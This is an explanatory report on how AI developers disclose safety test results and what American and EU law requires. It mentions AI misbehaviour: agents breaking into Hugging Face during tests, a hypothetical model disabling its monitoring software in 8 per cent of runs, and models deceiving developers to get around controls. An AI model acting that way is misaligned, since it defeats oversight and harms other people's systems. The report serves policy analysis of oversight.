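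For Claude Mythos 5, such a reviewer could have added one sentence to Anthropic's summary: "Browser attacks succeeded in 6.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, and the new safeguards that stopped them are not yet in use." Anthropic could have corrected factual errors in the sentence, but could not have removed it for being embarrassing. If Anthropic and the reviewer disagreed about what mattered, they could have published both views.

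Anthropic already does part of this through METR's published reviews of its risk reports and an AI review of one chapter of the Mythos 5 card. But neither kind of review covered the summary that most people read.

In medicine, the experts' digests in NEJM Journal Watch suggest that an outsider can write a fair summary, but peer reviewers missed most of the spin in the papers they read. So even a reviewer with no stake in the result needs a specific task, such as listing the regressions and broken tests before reading the company's draft.

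Neither finding tests the idea directly. Researchers could do so by giving one group of customers the company's summary, another the reviewer's summary, and a third the full report, then asking all three to make the same decision, such as whether to let a model browse the web while logged in to their email. The reviewer's summary would be working as intended if it brought people's decisions closer to those of the full-report group than the company's summary did.

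## What does the law require, and how soon must a failed test be disclosed?

Preregistration, open logs and outside summaries are all voluntary. However, several American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, and the EU expects developers to report on such tests to a regulator. Deadlines of a few days apply only to serious incidents. For a failed test alone, the company usually has until the day it releases the model to disclose the result.

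### California's SB 53

The first of the state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

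A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under that framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

The act doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, and it requires one only for assessments made under the framework, which the company writes itself. If a company stops two biological tests after alarming early results, it could argue that they were trial runs, not part of an assessment. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Instead, normally every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

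The rule most relevant to flattering summaries bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a manager sincerely trusted a reassuring score after the company's engineers had warned that the test was broken, a statement based on that score might be in good faith but not reasonable.

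Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no way to verify what companies publish. The attorney general would probably learn of a hidden result only from an employee. The act protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a missing test could not rely on this protection.

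### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act has most of the same rules. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the act, includes the same duty to publish summaries, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception. It allows a penalty of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

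Illinois uses the same model but adds an audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying.

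Each year, an outside auditor must check whether the company has followed the act's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe, but because the act bans misleading statements, it must consider whether the company's claims about catastrophic risk were misleading. None of the other checks in American law requires a yearly outside review of those claims.

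The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a "high-level summary" of its findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The act doesn't prevent the company from writing the summary itself, so the summary could be flattering, but readers can compare it with the redacted report.

Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. This could help projects such as Evaluation Cards, although the summaries may still leave out the number of refusals or crashed runs.

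In 2026, California passed two laws about those who assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", with requirements on their expertise, methods and independence. CIO Dive reports that the second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. A June 2026 version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, would open the registry by January 2029 and then bar unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. It would also let the public report an auditor's misconduct.

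Neither law, as described, requires a developer to commission an audit, but they may make it harder for a company to hire a friendly firm and present the result as independent.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* stresses that the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the act.

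Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a "model report" before they put a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the report's contents, including the analysis of risks, the model's behaviour, external evaluations and any material changes in risk. Companies must also update the report as risks change, which the Californian act doesn't expressly require for a report on a model already released.

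The full report goes to the regulator, and the code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European customers may therefore see the same flattering launch post as everyone else, even though the regulator has the full results.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

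One ground for a fine is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request from the Commission. The word "incomplete" makes this ground broader than the American bans, because the Commission wouldn't have to show that a missing result had misled anyone. But officials must first know enough to ask for the result.

### Claims that are true but misleading

Older American laws apply to every company that advertises a product or sells shares, whether or not there is a catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. Under its long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC looks at the overall impression an advert gives, so a literally true claim can be deceptive. It doesn't have to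 prove that the company meant to mislead.

If a headline score comes from a special harness and the scores beside it don't, a footnote may not be enough to correct the impression that they are comparable. The FTC could ask whether an ordinary customer would notice and understand the footnote. A vague boast such as "our most aligned model" is harder to challenge, because courts tend to assume that no reasonable buyer relies on general praise.

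Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate, the kind of figure that appears in launch posts. In its case against the company, the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model had been built for academic writing.

To win, the FTC would have had to prove that Workado made the claim, that the claim was false or lacked reasonable evidence, and that it mattered to customers. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The settlement bars the company from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The case is a useful precedent for inflated scores but less useful for omissions, because the FTC had a specific number to challenge.

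Securities law deals more directly with half-truths. Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone selling shares to leave out a material fact if the omission makes what they have said misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by saying nothing.

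So a company isn't liable under this part of the rule for publishing no safety results, but it may be liable if it tells investors its model "improved on safety tests" and leaves out an important test on which the model got worse. Shareholders who sue must also prove that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. A worse result on one safety test would rarely move a share price enough to make that easy. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares, including AI developers.

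### A summary that leaves out a regression

Suppose a new model disables its monitoring software in 8 per cent of test runs, up from 2 per cent for its predecessor. The developer writes this summary:

> The model remains below our threshold for loss of control. It refuses more weapons-related requests than its predecessor. Outside experts tested it before release.

All three sentences are true. What the law requires depends first on where the 8 per cent figure appears.

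If the developer ran the test under its safety framework and didn't publish the result anywhere, it has probably broken California's requirement to summarise its results. This is the clearest case, though the developer could argue that a summary needn't mention every test. If the result is in the system card, even on page 180, the developer has met the requirement, because the whole card counts as the report.

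The ban on misleading statements might still apply, but the outcome is much less certain. The act doesn't define "misleading" or specify whether a court should judge the summary alone or together with the card. The developer would point out that anyone could turn to page 180. The attorney general could answer that few people read that far, and that a company which mentions an improvement in the summary has no good reason to leave out a fourfold increase. If internal messages showed that staff had deleted the figure because it looked bad, the company would struggle to show good faith.

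The FTC would have a reasonable argument if the summary appeared in marketing to businesses planning to run the model on their own servers, because those customers would want to know about the monitoring software. An investor would have a weaker claim unless the omission affected the value of the shares. In Europe, the AI Office should have received the result before the release, regardless of what the public summary left out.

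Many of the regressions in earlier system cards fall outside the state laws. For example, successful browser attacks on Claude Mythos 5 increased. Someone could lose their savings to such an attack, but that loss is far below the $1 billion damage threshold. The small rise in sexual content from GPT-5.6 and the weak answers about self-harm also fall outside these laws. A company that left such results out of a summary would risk violating consumer law rather than SB 53.

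The state laws also contain little about errors discovered later. SB 53 does not expressly require a company to correct an old report if a tester discovers, three months after a release, that a reassuring score came from faulty software. The original statement may well have been reasonable when the company made it, but repeating it after the discovery would be much harder to defend.

### When a test reaches a real system

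Some tests that go wrong affect other people. In 2026, tests at three developers reached real computer systems. Anthropic had misconfigured some of its evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Google confirmed a case involving Gemini in September.

It would be natural to expect a legal duty to report such events within days, and the laws do have short deadlines.

| Law | Deadline for a serious incident | Who receives the report |
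|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, on the same basis | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |

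All three states also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly than the phrase suggests. Three of its four kinds require actual harm: access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Breaking into another company's computers is none of these three unless somebody is hurt or the harm is catastrophic.

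The fourth kind doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A hacking test isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its own developer, so the exception might not protect a company whose agents did so during one. But the break-in alone would not be enough without proof of both the deception and the increase in risk.

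California had the only state deadline already in force for all three developers' incidents. New York's act had not yet taken effect, and Illinois's governor did not sign SB 315 until 6 July. Those two laws wouldn't have changed much, because they define an incident in almost the same words as California's.

The narrow definition was partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Officials therefore receive fewer minor reports, but developers often don't have to report near misses, which may be the most useful warnings.

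The EU's five-day rule fits the Hugging Face case better. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as applying to serious cybersecurity breaches, with no mention of death or injury. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the reporting commitments cover a model's entire lifecycle, including the time before release. Whether the rule applies is still open to argument because, according to Latham & Watkins, the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The Commission published a form for such reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but a form can't determine which incidents must be reported.

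### When the clock starts

The deadlines run from the time the developer finds out, not from the event. In an invented case, a developer's agents break into another company's system on 1 March. The victim notices on 4 March, and on 10 March the developer traces the attack to its own test. If the event counts as a reportable incident everywhere, and the European clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, the latest dates are:

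| Law | Report due | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 13 March | 12 |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | 15 March | 14 |
| California | 25 March | 24 |

A developer that investigates slowly gets more time to disclose. New York and Illinois limit this a little, because their clocks start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't finished investigating. It's less clear what happens if the evidence was in the logs on 2 March and nobody read them. A company arguably hasn't "learned" what none of its staff has seen. This gives developers a reason not to look closely. According to act legal, the Commission considers it essential for developers to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs.

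None of these incident rules requires the developer to tell the public. California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The rules also don't require the developer to tell the company whose systems its model entered, though other laws on hacking or stolen personal data might.

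The deadline for public disclosure is therefore usually the next model release, when the developer has to summarise its risk assessments. If the developer never releases the model, there may be no public deadline.

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't fill this gap. But a company that advertises its compliance and doesn't comply may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC could treat that like any other false claim.

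### Does liability make companies disclose less?

A company's lawyers have reason to advise silence. The ban on misleading statements applies only to a company that makes one, and every extra result in a system card could contradict the summary. The Supreme Court's distinction between half-truths and silence also supports that advice.

Research on shareholder lawsuits provides some evidence of how liability affects disclosure. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied companies involved in 827 lawsuits over what they had told investors. The companies gave investors less information after being sued. But Douglas Skinner, in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), argued that the fear of lawsuits leads managers to announce poor earnings early, before a sudden fall in the share price gives shareholders a reason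 to sue. Both effects could be real. Liability may encourage a company to admit a failure that is bound to come out, but to say less about one that might stay hidden.

Most failed AI tests are of the second kind. A drop in earnings must eventually appear in the accounts, but outsiders may never learn that a company abandoned a test. On this reasoning, the threat of penalties for misleading statements would encourage companies to shorten their system cards more than to report candidly.

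The new state laws will probably have little effect, though. Their penalties are low for companies of this size, and the good-faith exception protects honest mistakes. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so publishing an awkward result doesn't expose a company to thousands of claims under them. California's act has no such express bar, but only the attorney general can seek its penalty. Staying silent is also risky, since failing to publish a required report can bring the same fine as a misleading statement.

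California's legislators seem to have taken the worry seriously. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the good-faith exception among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to the present $1 million. The exception is easier to justify than the cut because it protects a developer that honestly reports a confusing result and turns out to be wrong, while the lower maximum also helps a developer that deliberately hides a result.

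The argument about silence is strongest where disclosure is optional. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but doesn't reward them for it, and any extra statement about catastrophic risk falls under the ban. Lawmakers could change that by requiring reports to include more details, such as every planned test, the number of invalid runs and any regression above a stated size. A company would then break the law by omitting a required result, so its lawyers would have less reason to recommend silence.
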